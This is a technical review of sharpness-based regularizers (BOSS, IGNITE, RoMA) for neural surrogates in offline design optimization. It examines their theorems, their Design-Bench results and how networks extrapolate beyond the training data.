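Training then minimises the loss plus λS⁺, with λ = 0.001. Since S⁺ never exceeds 1, the penalty never exceeds 0.001, so the surrogate that minimises the sum has a training loss at most 0.001 above the lowest possible. In effect, the penalty breaks ties between surrogates that fit equally well by choosing the least sensitive, which matches the stated aim.

Dao and colleagues also argue that the alternating updates converge, assuming that the gradient of S with respect to the noise settings never falls below a fixed positive size. This assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the penalty makes the surrogate less sensitive, because S and this gradient then both approach zero for every permitted noise.

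### IGNITE: the worst change within a radius

IGNITE replaces the probability by a maximum. Its surrogate sharpness is

R(θ) = max over ‖γ‖ ≤ ρ of |F(θ + γ) − F(θ)|

As in SAM, a tangent makes this easy to compute. The worst change of length ρ points along g or directly against it, so

R(θ) ≈ ρ‖g‖

A network with one input, two weights in series and no activation function computes f̂ = θ₁θ₂x. If the average x is 1, then F = θ₁θ₂ and g = (θ₂, θ₁). At θ = (3, 4), g has length 5. With ρ = 0.05, the approximation gives a sharpness of 0.25, and the exact value is 0.251.

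To first order, BOSS and IGNITE both restrain ‖g‖, since with μ = 0 the sensitivity S depends on the surrogate only through ‖g‖. BOSS considers random noise in the weights, whereas IGNITE considers a change along g. In a network with 4.3 million weights, the size of the standard Ant surrogate, random noise with σ = 0.01 has a total length of about 21 but typically moves F by only 0.01‖g‖, because a random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to g. A change of length 0.05 along g moves F by 0.05‖g‖, five times as much. The first-order approximation is also less reliable for BOSS, because in a network that wide, noise of 0.01 per weight is not much smaller than the weights themselves.

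Dao and colleagues impose sharpness as a constraint:

minimise L(θ) subject to ρ‖g‖ ≤ τ

with ρ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, so that g may have a length of at most 2. A multiplier λ sets how strongly the constraint acts. After each batch, the algorithm moves θ to lower L(θ) + λρ‖g‖ and then updates

λ ← λ + η(ρ‖g‖ − τ)

where η is a step size of 0.001. While the surrogate is too sharp, λ rises and the pressure grows. Once the surrogate meets the limit, λ falls. The published algorithm does not stop λ from falling below zero, at which point the update would start to make the surrogate sharper. An implementation should hold λ at zero instead.

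Lowering ‖g‖ requires its gradient, which is Hg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian of F, the matrix of its second derivatives in the weights. For 4.3 million weights, H has more than 18 trillion entries. IGNITE needs only the product of H with a single vector, and it estimates this product by comparing two gradients:

Hg/‖g‖ ≈ (1/r) [∇F(θ + r g/‖g‖) − ∇F(θ)]

In the two-weight network, g/‖g‖ is (0.8, 0.6). A step of r = 0.05 in that direction moves the weights from (3, 4) to (3.04, 4.03) and changes the gradient of F from (4, 3) to (4.03, 3.04). Dividing the difference by 0.05 gives (0.6, 0.8), which is the exact answer here because F is quadratic. In a deep network, the estimate is inaccurate when r is large and dominated by rounding error when r is very small. Dao and colleagues report that IGNITE lengthened training by about 15 per cent on average.

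### Opposite changes cancel

Both methods track an average, which can stay the same while individual predictions change a lot. A weight change that adds 0.1 to every prediction moves F by 0.1, so the penalty responds to it. Yet this change is harmless, because every design keeps its rank and gradient ascent follows the same path. If a weight change instead raises half the predictions by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1, F stays the same and the penalty does not respond, even though a different design may now score highest.

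A linear surrogate with a constant term, f̂ = θ·x + b, is an extreme case. If the inputs have mean zero, as standardised inputs do, F equals b whatever θ is. The gradient of F is then zero with respect to θ and 1 with respect to b, so neither penalty affects θ, the slope that the search climbs.

One of the BOSS theorems proves that high sensitivity implies brittle predictions. If S is at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the noise changes the prediction at some training design by τ or more, and changes the prediction at every other design within τ/(4K) of it by at least τ/2. Here K is the largest Lipschitz constant among the perturbed surrogates. With τ = 0.1 and K = 1, this brittle region has a radius of 0.025. The theorem does not answer the objection, because a designer who has trained with BOSS needs low sensitivity to rule out brittle predictions, and the cancelling changes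 show that it does not.

Penalising the average of cᵢ² instead of the square of the average would remove the problem. SAM, the older method, already does this when the surrogate fits exactly, so in this respect it measures something closer to what a designer wants. But in most of their comparisons, Dao and colleagues found larger benchmark gains with IGNITE than with SAM.

### Is the true objective within reach of the weights?

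Dao and colleagues motivate surrogate sharpness by supposing that some weight change γ* of length at most ρ would turn the surrogate into the true objective. If no change within that length can alter the predictions much, the surrogate must already be close to the true objective.

The argument is valid, but its premise is very strong. For a network with 4.3 million weights, a total change of 0.05 amounts to about 0.00002 per weight. The true objective would have to be a network of the same shape whose weights are almost identical to the surrogate's. A physics simulator is not such a network, and a designer could not confirm the premise from the data. A larger radius makes the premise more plausible but also makes a small sharpness harder to achieve.

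Even when the premise holds, the conclusion concerns F and means that the surrogate's average prediction over the training designs is close to their average true score. Ordinary training already ensures this. To protect a search, the predictions would have to be stable at each design separately, including designs far from the data.

### What the IGNITE theorem bounds

The main theorem in the IGNITE paper links sharpness on the training designs, R_data, to sharpness averaged over the whole distribution that the designs came from, R_new. Leaving out some small terms, it states that with high probability

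R_new ≤ [(2Gρ + λ_max ρ²) / (σ² p λ_min)] × [R_data + √(p ln(1 + ‖θ‖²/(pσ²)) / n)]

Here G is the length of the gradient of the average prediction over that distribution, λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures of that average prediction as the weights change, and σ is the size of an imaginary random noise that the proof uses. The proof has three steps:

- A PAC-Bayes bound, of the kind that also underlies SAM, shows that random noise affects the average prediction on new designs about as much as it does on the training designs, up to the square-root term.
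- Random noise shorter than ρ cannot do more damage on the training designs than the worst change of length ρ, which is R_data.
- The curvatures convert the effect of random noise on new designs into the effect of the worst change.

The middle step needs noise that is nearly always shorter than ρ, so σ√p can be at most about ρ. The theorem omits this condition. With the condition included, the first bracket is at least 1 and the logarithm is at least ln(1 + ‖θ‖²/ρ²). For the standard Ant surrogate, with 4.3 million weights and 15,005 visible bodies, the right-hand side is then at least 41, even if the weights have a total length of only 1. The theorem also assumes that predictions lie between 0 and 1, so R_new cannot exceed 1 and the bound is uninformative. The same is true of a much smaller network with about 12,000 weights, roughly the size of RoMA's surrogate on this task, where the right-hand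 side is still at least 2.

If the bound is uninformative at realistic sizes, the theorem supports IGNITE no more than the intuition behind the method does. This does not show that the method fails, and many bounds for neural networks have the same defect.

Even a much tighter bound would not cover the designs a search picks. R_new describes fresh designs drawn independently from the distribution that produced the data. A search picks designs because the surrogate scores them highly, so they depend on the same weights whose sharpness is in question. Benchmark data do not fit the assumption of independent draws from one distribution well either. Trabucco and colleagues collected the Ant bodies by running an evolutionary search from random starting bodies, so later bodies depend on earlier ones. The withheld best bodies also follow a different distribution from the visible ones.

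### An assumption that ordinary networks break

The last step of the proof needs λ_min to be positive. Dao and colleagues assume that for all weights within some distance of zero, the average prediction curves upwards along every direction in weight space, meaning that its Hessian is positive definite.

A network with a linear output layer cannot satisfy this. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the last hidden units plus a constant:

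f̂(x) = a·h(x) + b

With the earlier layers held fixed, F is linear in a and b. It has no curvature in those directions, so λ_min is zero or negative. In the two-weight network, F = θ₁θ₂ curves upwards along (1, 1) and downwards along (1, −1).

Passing the output through a sigmoid, which would also keep predictions between 0 and 1, does not solve the problem for the usual activations. The assumption applies even when every weight is zero. ReLU and tanh units then output zero, so changing a does not affect the prediction, and the curvature in that direction is again zero.

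The paper does prove that the assumption is possible for some surrogate. Its example starts from a function of fixed features, which a separate network has learned beforehand:

r(x; θ) = θ·m(x) + k √(Σⱼ vⱼ(x) θⱼ²)

where m(x) and v(x) are the means and variances of the features and k is a constant. The surrogate is the quadratic approximation to r around a reference point θ₊. Since a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, it is enough to make the curvature positive at θ₊.

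That does not quite work for this r. Doubling θ doubles r, so r follows a straight line along the ray from zero through θ₊, and its curvature in that direction is zero. The published proof misses this because it keeps only the diagonal entries of a matrix that has others. With two weights, both variances equal to 1 and θ₊ = (½, ½), the full curvature matrix is proportional to

[ 1 −1 ]
[ −1 1 ]

An equal change to both weights gives zero. The diagonal alone would suggest positive curvature in every direction.

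Adding a small multiple of ‖θ‖² to r fixes this by making every curvature positive, and the theorem still holds because it requires only that a suitable function exist. But the added term is the same for every design, so it doesn't help choose between them. The repaired surrogate is also quadratic in its weights and uses fixed features, unlike a neural network whose layers all learn together. The theorem therefore shows that the assumption can be met, but not whether any surrogate used in practice meets it.

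### Thresholds that cannot be met

A linear output layer also prevents the surrogate from meeting a sharpness threshold below 0.05 when ρ = 0.05. Raising the constant b raises every prediction by the same amount, so the derivative of F with respect to b is exactly 1. The gradient g therefore has length at least 1, and the sharpness ρ‖g‖ is at least 0.05 whatever the other weights are.

A threshold of exactly 0.05 is hardly better, because it requires the derivatives with respect to all the other weights to be zero. For an output weight, that derivative is the average activity of the hidden unit it connects to, and a ReLU unit has zero average activity only if it outputs zero for every training design. If all these units output zero, the surrogate predicts the same score for every training design.

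Dao and colleagues tried seven thresholds from 0.01 to 0.5 with two search methods. At 0.01 and 0.05, IGNITE gave worse results than no regularization. They explain that at these thresholds the regularizer dominates the loss and the surrogate no longer fits the data. A more exact explanation is possible if their networks have an output constant and no squashing function, which the paper does not specify. In that case, the constraint cannot be satisfied at a threshold of 0.01, so every update adds at least 0.001 × (0.05 − 0.01), or 0.00004, to λ. Starting from 0.01, λ doubles within 250 updates and keeps rising for as long as training lasts.

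The chosen threshold of 0.1 allows g a length of up to 2. The constant b contributes a component of 1, and because components combine as squares, the other weights together can contribute at most √3, or about 1.7. Leaving b out of the penalty would remove the problem and lose nothing, since b doesn't affect which design the search chooses.

### Sharpness at the designs the search found

Since the theorem does not cover designs chosen by a search, the most relevant evidence is a direct measurement. Dao and colleagues computed ρ‖g‖ with the average taken over the designs that a search had found, instead of the training designs. On TF Bind 10, the ten-letter DNA task, they report:

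| Search method | Without IGNITE | With IGNITE |
|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| REINFORCE | 0.24 | 0.14 |

REINFORCE trains a probability distribution to generate designs with high predicted scores. Sharpness fell by about 40 per cent with both methods, so a penalty on the training designs also reduces sharpness on other designs.

The sharpness at the designs found by gradient ascent is still more than six times IGNITE's training threshold of 0.1. Most of whatever stability the constraint secured on the data had been lost by the time the search stopped.

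There is a simple reason to expect this. In a ReLU network with m layers and no constant terms, multiplying all the weights by a factor s multiplies the prediction by sᵐ. It follows that θ·g = mF, and hence

‖g‖ ≥ m|F| / ‖θ‖

A set of designs with a high average prediction must therefore have high sharpness, and a search looks for such designs. The same inequality complicates the comparison in the table, because Dao and colleagues measured each surrogate at the designs its own search had found. If the search with IGNITE ended at designs with lower predictions, that alone would reduce sharpness. Lower predictions could be a real benefit if the plain surrogate was overestimating, but the sharpness figures don't show whether it was.

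Sharpness can also fall without any change in the predictions. The two-weight network computes the same function at θ = (12, 1) as at θ = (3.46, 3.46), because the weights multiply to 12 in both cases. Its gradient has length 12.04 in the first case and 4.90 in the second. RoMA's relative radius reduces this distortion, but SAM, BOSS and IGNITE measure weight changes on an absolute scale. Some of the 40 per cent may therefore come from a more even balance between layers, which would not change the search.

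Dao and colleagues also measured how BOSS affects prediction error, which does not have these ambiguities. They trained surrogates on the visible part of the two DNA tasks and tested them on designs with higher scores than any in the training data. BOSS lowered the typical error for the surrogates of two existing methods, and surrogates with lower error also tended to lead to better final designs. This is better evidence than a fall in sharpness, because it compares predictions with true scores above the training range. But the test designs were a fixed set of real sequences, whereas a search selects the few designs with the highest predicted scores.

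## How large are the measured gains on design benchmarks?

In most published cases, adding BOSS or IGNITE to an existing search method raises its best normalised Design-Bench score by less than 0.01. RoMA's originally reported gains were larger, but it did much worse when another group ran it on a later version of the benchmark.

### RoMA's original scores

Yu and colleagues ran RoMA 16 times on each of six tasks. On their scale, where the best visible design scores 1, RoMA's best designs averaged 1.705 across the tasks. NEMO, which refits its models under different assumed scores for each candidate, came second with 1.687. RoMA's lead was wider for the median design, at 1.103 against 0.960.

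The gains are less even in the raw scores. The table compares RoMA with whichever other method had the highest mean, and shows each mean plus or minus the standard deviation between runs. Conservative objective models (COMs) are a form of conservative training. CbAS draws designs from a generative model that gradually concentrates on designs with high predicted scores.

| Task | Best visible design | RoMA | Highest mean among the others |
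|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 3.152 | 3.357 ± 0.024 | 3.408 ± 0.029 (CbAS) |
| Molecule | 6.558 | 6.890 ± 0.122 | 6.876 ± 0.128 (COMs) |
| Superconductor | 73.9 | 103.9 ± 5.5 | 127.0 ± 7.3 (NEMO) |
| Hopper | 1,362 | 2,467 ± 359 | 2,396 ± 562 (COMs) |
| Ant | 108.5 | 468.5 ± 12.7 | 399.9 ± 4.9 (gradient ascent) |
| D'Kitty | 215.9 | 384.3 ± 51.7 | 431.6 ± 47.8 (NEMO) |

Yu and colleagues state that RoMA outperforms all other methods on four of the six tasks. They count a result as best if it lies within one standard deviation of the highest mean. On D'Kitty, RoMA is half a point above the resulting cut-off of 383.8, but NEMO, CbAS and plain gradient ascent all had higher means. On Molecule and Hopper, RoMA's lead over COMs is less than half the standard error of the difference, so those two are ties. Of the four tasks, RoMA clearly wins only on Ant. By mean score, it came third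 on Superconductor and fourth on the protein task, though the paper describes it as the runner-up on both.

The result for the median design is stronger. RoMA's median design beat the best visible design on the protein, Ant and D'Kitty tasks. Much of the high average comes from Ant, where the median score was 370.8 and the best visible score was 108.5. On Hopper, the median score was 560, less than half the best visible score. The comparison of medians does not include COMs.

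Most of the competing scores come from earlier papers, so differences in setup may account for some of the gaps. Yu and colleagues ran the other methods themselves on two tasks, Superconductor and Molecule. About 30 per cent of RoMA's Superconductor designs and 4 per cent of its Molecule designs beat the best visible design, higher shares than any competitor achieved.

### RoMA in later reruns

In the BOSS experiments, Dao and colleagues ran RoMA and ten other methods eight times each on the newer version of Design-Bench. These are the mean scores of the best and the median design, without any BOSS penalty:

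| Task | Best visible | RoMA, best | Gradient ascent, best | COMs, best | RoMA, median | Gradient ascent, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.574 | 0.299 | 0.896 | 0.227 | 0.140 | 0.502 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.821 | 0.871 | 0.937 | 0.612 | 0.616 | 0.862 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.483 | 0.356 | 0.459 | 0.384 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.665 | 0.980 | 0.946 | 0.489 | 0.613 | 0.593 |
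| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.547 | 0.647 | 0.628 | 0.518 | 0.472 | 0.474 |
| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.633 | 0.640 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

RoMA's best design beat plain gradient ascent's only on Ant. Averaged over the six tasks, RoMA scored 0.62, gradient ascent 0.66 and COMs 0.75. On both DNA tasks, RoMA had the lowest best score of all 11 methods. Its advantage in median score had also mostly disappeared, although its median on TF Bind 10 was the highest of the 11. The IGNITE paper reports almost the same best scores from 16 further runs per task, with 0.569 on Ant and 0.665 on TF Bind 8.

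The change of scale explains some of the contrast with the original paper, but not why RoMA fell behind gradient ascent. The change in tasks probably explains more. The older Ant designs were made by adding Gaussian noise to the robot's normal body, so every visible design was a variation on a body that worked. Plain gradient ascent more than tripled the best visible score on that task. The newer bodies evolved from random ones, and gradient ascent makes them worse. RoMA still scores nearly twice as high as gradient ascent on the new task, but this only matches the best design already available.

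Old Superconductor scores can be roughly converted to the new scale because the best visible design is 73.9 in the old units and 0.400 in the new ones. If the bottom of the scale is close to zero, RoMA's original 103.9 corresponds to about 0.56, COMs' 110.0 to about 0.60 and gradient ascent's 89.6 to about 0.49. In the rerun, RoMA got 0.490, COMs 0.483 and gradient ascent 0.506. Both regularised methods lost their lead over gradient ascent, so a poor rerun of RoMA alone would not explain this. The task had also changed in at least one way, since the older version described a material by 81 numbers and the newer one uses 86.

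Settings may matter more on the DNA tasks because they were not among RoMA's original six, so anyone running RoMA on them has to choose the noise, the radius and the autoencoder afresh. The score of 0.665 on TF Bind 8 is suspicious because its standard deviation was 0.000 in both papers, over 24 runs in total, while the median design varied from run to run. A surrogate that was merely inaccurate should mislead the search in different ways each time, so an identical score looks more like a mechanical limit, perhaps a decoder that cannot produce the better sequences or a step size that shrinks to zero too early. On Ant, RoMA started from the best visible bodies and ended with a median of 0.227, which means that the search did not stall but moved most of them a long way and made them worse.

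### What BOSS and IGNITE add to other methods

BOSS and IGNITE are penalties added to other methods, so Dao and colleagues tested each of 11 methods with and without them. They report the improvements as percentages, but these are differences in normalised score multiplied by 100. For example, gradient ascent's score on Ant rises from 0.299 to 0.314, which they report as a gain of 1.5 per cent, although the score rose by 5 per cent. "Points" is a clearer name for this unit, where one point is a hundredth of the range between the worst and best designs on record.

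| | BOSS | IGNITE |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of method and task | 66 | 44 |
| Runs of each | 8 | 16 |
| Best score rose / unchanged / fell | 56 / 7 / 3 | 35 / 5 / 4 |
| Average gain where the score rose | 2.08 points | 1.91 points |
| Average change over all combinations | 1.75 points | 1.49 points |
| Middle value of all the changes | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |

The papers' headline averages cover only the cases that improved. Including the other cases lowers the averages somewhat, and the medians are lower still because a few large gains pull the averages up.

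In one of those cases, REINFORCE on TF Bind 10, BOSS raised the best score by 30 points, from 0.664 to 0.964. The appendix repeats the 0.964 and uses it in further calculations, so it is not a slip in a single table, but the repetition does not independently confirm it. An average of 0.964 over eight runs would mean that nearly every run found one of the very best of about a million sequences. Yet the 75th percentile and median of the same sets of designs barely changed, going from 0.512 to 0.511 and from 0.468 to 0.472. With REINFORCE on the same task, the closely related BOSS-2 reached 0.671 and IGNITE 0.670, and no other method in either paper got above 0.71 on the task. Whether the result is an error or a remarkable success, it is weak evidence of how BOSS normally performs. Without it, the average BOSS gain falls from 2.08 to 1.58 points among the improved cases and from 1.75 to 1.32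 over all cases.

The next largest BOSS gain is 9.4 points, for the evolutionary search method CMA-ES on Ant. The score rose from 1.915 to 2.009, with standard deviations of 0.909 and 1.540. Dao and colleagues call this a new state of the art, but the gain is much smaller than the variation between runs, so it is not good evidence of an improvement.

### Gains and the spread between runs

Most of the other gains are also small compared with the variation between runs, so a typical entry in these tables is weak evidence on its own. If the runs with and without the penalty are independent, the gain reaches two standard errors of the difference in about 8 of the 66 BOSS cases and 7 of the 44 IGNITE cases.

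The consistency of the signs is stronger evidence. A useless penalty should lower the score about as often as it raises it, but the score rose in 56 cases and fell in 3. That is fewer falls than the reported standard deviations would predict. If the true gains were exactly those in the BOSS paper, noise alone should produce about 12 falls in a repeat of the experiment with independent runs. If each pair of runs shared its random seeds, much of the noise would cancel and the comparison would be more precise than the standard deviations imply. Choosing settings by looking at the same scores could also reduce the number of falls.

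The BOSS and IGNITE papers both report scores without any penalty for the same 11 methods on the same four tasks. These 44 pairs of scores should agree, but they differ by 1.3 points on average (median 0.7). Switching from one paper's runs to the other's therefore changes a score about as much as adding a penalty does. The largest disagreement is for REINFORCE on D'Kitty, which scores 0.674 in the BOSS paper and 0.546 in the IGNITE paper. IGNITE's largest gain, 9.6 points, is for the same method and task, and it raises the score to 0.642, still below the BOSS paper's score without a penalty.

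### The best design and the typical design

BOSS shows no overall benefit for the median design. Its median score rose in 23 of the 66 cases and fell in 24. REINFORCE on D'Kitty again stands out, with the median rising from 0.454 to 0.697. The spread between runs also shrank there, from 0.192 to 0.011, so BOSS seems to have fixed a search that often failed. The changes in the other 65 cases add up to slightly less than zero. At the 75th percentile, 24 scores rose and 21 fell, counting as a fall one change from 0.821 to 0.801 that the table prints as a gain. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that improvement is much less likely at these percentiles.

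IGNITE did a little better, with the median rising in 23 cases and falling in 15. Almost all the benefit was on D'Kitty, where gradient ascent's median rose from 0.600 to 0.746 and its two ensemble versions gained 4 and 6 points. The average change across the other three tasks was −0.2 points.

The best of 128 designs improves but the median does not, which does not fit well with the usual explanation that a smoother surrogate misleads the search less often. If that were the reason, the median should improve too. A wider spread of designs could also produce this pattern, because a few more extreme results are enough to raise the maximum. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

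### Are ordinary weight penalties enough?

Dao and colleagues compared IGNITE with SAM, which flattens the training loss, and with two much simpler penalties, L1 regularization (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 regularization (the sum of their squares). The table shows the gains in points, averaged over Ant, D'Kitty and the two DNA tasks.

| Penalty | Added to REINFORCE | Added to gradient ascent |
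|---|---|---|
| IGNITE | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| SAM | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| L1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| L2 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

IGNITE had the largest gain in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was gradient ascent on TF Bind 10, where SAM gained 1.1 points and IGNITE gained 0.2. The ranking is therefore fairly clear, but the size of the gains is less certain. With REINFORCE, D'Kitty accounts for more than half of IGNITE's average gain and about two thirds or more of each other penalty's, and single runs on D'Kitty without a penalty had a standard deviation of 0.208. With gradient ascent, none of the four penalties had an average gain of a full point.

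Averaged over both search methods, L1 achieves nearly 40 per cent of IGNITE's gain and SAM a little over half. So any penalty that restrains the weights can provide part of the gain from regularizing surrogate sharpness. The comparison may favour IGNITE, because Dao and colleagues ran SAM with a fixed coefficient of 1 but chose IGNITE's threshold after comparing seven values on two of the four tasks.

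The BOSS paper also reports a smaller test, using 50 steps of gradient ascent on Superconductor and TF Bind 8. L1 and L2 both improved on the plain surrogate, and BOSS improved on it more. Neither paper compares its penalty with a direct limit on the surrogate's slope with respect to the design, such as spectral normalization. These experiments therefore cannot show whether robustness to weight changes is a better target than smoothness in the input.

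### Choosing the strength without the true objective

All these methods have a strength that a designer must choose without querying the true objective.

RoMA has the simplest rule for choosing settings. Yu and colleagues use the largest radius at which training stays stable, and keep the other main settings the same for every task. A designer can follow this rule by watching the training loss. To test the rule, Yu and colleagues scored four other combinations of settings on each task. The rule's settings scored best on the protein, Hopper and D'Kitty tasks. Another combination did better on Molecule, Superconductor and Ant, but by at most 2.3 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. The test covered only the older tasks, so we don't know whether the rule would have found good settings for the DNA tasks on which RoMA later did badly.

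To choose settings for BOSS without the oracle, Dao and colleagues propose using a surrogate trained by another method, COMs, on the same visible data. This substitute scores the designs that gradient ascent finds under each setting. In separate tests on Superconductor and TF Bind 8, tuning with the substitute gave the same sensitivity threshold, number of noise samples and noise limits as tuning with the real oracle. The agreement is encouraging, but the substitute was trained on the same data as the surrogate under test, so a setting that exploits an error the two models share will score well. The tests also cover only one search method.

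The weight λ on the BOSS penalty is a different matter, because the published comparison uses scores from the real oracle. With gradient ascent, the results were:

| λ | Ant | TF Bind 8 |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 0.299 | 0.980 |
| 0.0001 | 0.295 | 0.976 |
| 0.001 (chosen) | 0.314 | 0.986 |
| 0.01 | 0.307 | 0.967 |
| 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.968 |

On TF Bind 8, three of the four values of the penalty strength λ did worse than no penalty. Setting λ ten times too high or too low would have turned a small gain into a small loss.

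Picking the best row also inflates the gain slightly, an effect known as the winner's curse. If λ made no difference and all four rows had the same true average, the highest of the four noisy averages would still exceed it by about one standard error, which is roughly 0.005 on TF Bind 8 and 0.011 on Ant. The reported gains were 0.006 and 0.015, so selection alone could produce most of the improvement for these two entries.

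For IGNITE, Dao and colleagues chose the initial penalty weight and the radius by grid search. They chose the sharpness threshold and the multiplier's step size based on the measured improvement of gradient ascent and COMs on Ant and TF Bind 10. Both very high thresholds and the lowest ones produced worse designs than using no penalty.

Tuning on the oracle does not seem to explain most of the average gain. If it did, gradient ascent and COMs should have gained the most, but with IGNITE they gained only 0.3 points on average, while the other nine methods gained 1.7. The average gain was 1.6 points on the two tasks used for tuning and 1.4 on the other two. Nearly every method and task also used the same setting, which leaves much less room for overfitting than choosing one for each.

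Carrying the settings over to a new problem is harder. The BOSS threshold of 0.1, like a slope limit, depends on the units of the scores. Standardising the scores removes that dependence, but the threshold still depends on the network's size and the scale of its weights. The benchmark results also show that the useful range of regularization strengths can be narrow.

Another kind of selection affects the comparison of BOSS with two newer methods, DDOM and tri-mentoring. For each task, the BOSS row in that table gives the highest score from any combination of BOSS with an optimization method, and the best combination differs on almost every task. For example, the score comes from BOSS with gradient ascent on Superconductor, with REINFORCE on TF Bind 10 and with Bayesian optimization on ChEMBL. No single combination achieved all these scores, and a designer could not have known in advance which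 one to use.

### Rankings in 2026

Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks, leaving out ChEMBL, and ranked them by the best of 128 designs. Their own method, UGTL, which learns from artificial search paths, had the best average rank at 3.1. LTR, which trains the surrogate to order designs correctly instead of predicting their exact scores, came second at 4.8, and BDI came third at 5.9. RoMA ranked below these three, and the comparison did not include BOSS or IGNITE. Qian and colleagues took the scores of 20 of the 24 older methods, including RoMA, from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods.

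Plain gradient ascent ranked in the middle, with an average rank of 12.0, ahead of several more elaborate methods. Its scores differed widely between tasks, with 0.969 on TF Bind 8 and 0.273 on Ant, less than half the score of the best body in the visible data. Using the lowest prediction from an ensemble of surrogates improved the average rank only to 11.6.

Gains of the size that BOSS and IGNITE report would barely change such a table. Adding BOSS's 1.5 points to gradient ascent on Ant would raise its score to 0.288, just above the ensemble version's 0.282 but far below CbAS at 0.846 and CMA-ES at 1.712. In the BOSS paper's own runs on Ant, the smoothing penalty raised gradient ascent from 0.299 to 0.314, while COMs scored 0.896 without the penalty.

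## Which false peaks can smoothing remove, and which does it leave?

Smoothing removes narrow false peaks but leaves broad errors almost unchanged. It also does little to correct a prediction that keeps rising in a straight line away from the data. A search therefore gains from smoothing mainly when it would otherwise have followed a narrow false peak.

### Narrow peaks

The simplest form of smoothing replaces the surrogate's prediction at each design with its average over nearby designs. Suppose the surrogate is correct except for a false peak in the shape of a Gaussian bump, with height h and width w:

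h exp(−‖x‖² / 2w²)

Averaging this bump over normal noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate gives another Gaussian bump. Its width is √(w² + s²) and its height is

h × (w² / (w² + s²))^(n/2)

where n is the number of dimensions. Each dimension multiplies the height by w/√(w² + s²), so a narrow peak shrinks much more when there are many dimensions. For s = 0.2, these fractions of the height remain:

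| Width of the false peak | 1 dimension | 10 dimensions | 60 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.0003 | 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

An error of width 2 is still fairly local in sixty dimensions, where two random designs are about 11 apart if the coordinates are independent and standardised. Yet averaging leaves it with three quarters of its height. Averaging also spreads the error out without changing its total volume, so predictions further from its centre become slightly too high.

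The tiny fractions for narrow peaks assume that the peak is narrow in every direction. If its width varies by direction, the fraction of height it keeps is the product of a separate factor for each direction. A false ridge that is 0.1 wide in one direction and very long in the other 59 keeps 45 per cent of its height, the same as a one-dimensional peak of that width. Neural networks can easily produce such ridges, because each first-layer unit responds to changes in the design along only one direction.

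A slope limit also acts mainly on narrow peaks, but its effect does not depend on the number of dimensions. A Gaussian bump of height h and width w has a maximum slope of about 0.61h/w, so on an otherwise flat surrogate, a slope limit of K allows a false peak of height up to about 1.65Kw. With K = 1, a peak of width 0.1 can reach a height of 0.165, and a peak of width 2 can reach 3.3.

Training with noisy inputs has a similar effect near the data, but its limiting solution averages the measured scores rather than an existing surrogate's predictions. None of these methods can distinguish a false peak from a true one of the same width.

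### Slopes that continue beyond the data

Averaging over mean-zero noise leaves a straight line unchanged, because the average of a + b·(x + δ) is a + b·x. It shifts a broad quadratic up or down by a constant, which doesn't change the gradient or the location of the maximum. A slope limit of K restricts a straight line, but still allows it to rise by K times the distance from the data.

Straight lines matter because a ReLU network's output eventually follows one as the input moves away from the data along a ray from the origin. The network has finitely many linear pieces, each covering a convex region. A ray can enter each region at most once, so it must eventually stay in the last one it enters. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used this fact in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* to prove that a classifier's confidence approaches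 100 per cent along almost every ray.

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem needs an unbounded space. Most design searches are bounded, so how soon the straight line begins matters more. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it begins almost immediately. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions of ReLU networks outside the training range, the lines always accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also proved that, for extremely wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches its final value at a rate inversely proportional to the distance.

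Most other activations do not solve the problem. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks to fit x² between −3 and 3, then checked their predictions outside that range. Networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, kept rising on both sides in 14 of 15 cases. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above the highest value in its training range, which was 9. Like GELU units, RoMA's softplus units approach a straight line on one side and zero on the other, so a RoMA surrogate probably also continues in straight lines outside its training data.

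A straight continuation is harmless if it slopes downwards. When the data surround a peak, the surrogate learns that scores fall on every side, and its predictions keep falling beyond the data. A continuation is dangerous when the data end where scores are still rising, because the predictions then keep rising. Design-Bench makes this likely by withholding the best designs, and a real laboratory that has not yet found the optimum may be in the same position.

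*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) also gives evidence against runaway predictions. It tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs usually drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average score. The network's layers respond weakly to unfamiliar inputs, so the constant terms dominate the output. A surrogate that behaved this way would rate distant designs as mediocre, so optimizing its predictions would not favour them. But the paper also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are the kind that gradient ascent produces, so a surrogate's predictions could return to the average in most directions and still rise in the direction the search takes.

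Some models return to a constant far from the training data by construction, including RBF networks, which sum Gaussian bumps centred on the training points, and Gaussian processes with the usual kernels. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient ascent scored 0.948 on the Ant benchmark with a Gaussian process and 0.293 with a neural network. We would expect this gap if runaway slopes cause much of the damage on Ant. However, the Gaussian process did worse on both DNA tasks (0.770 against 0.923 and 0.599 against 0.732), and the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

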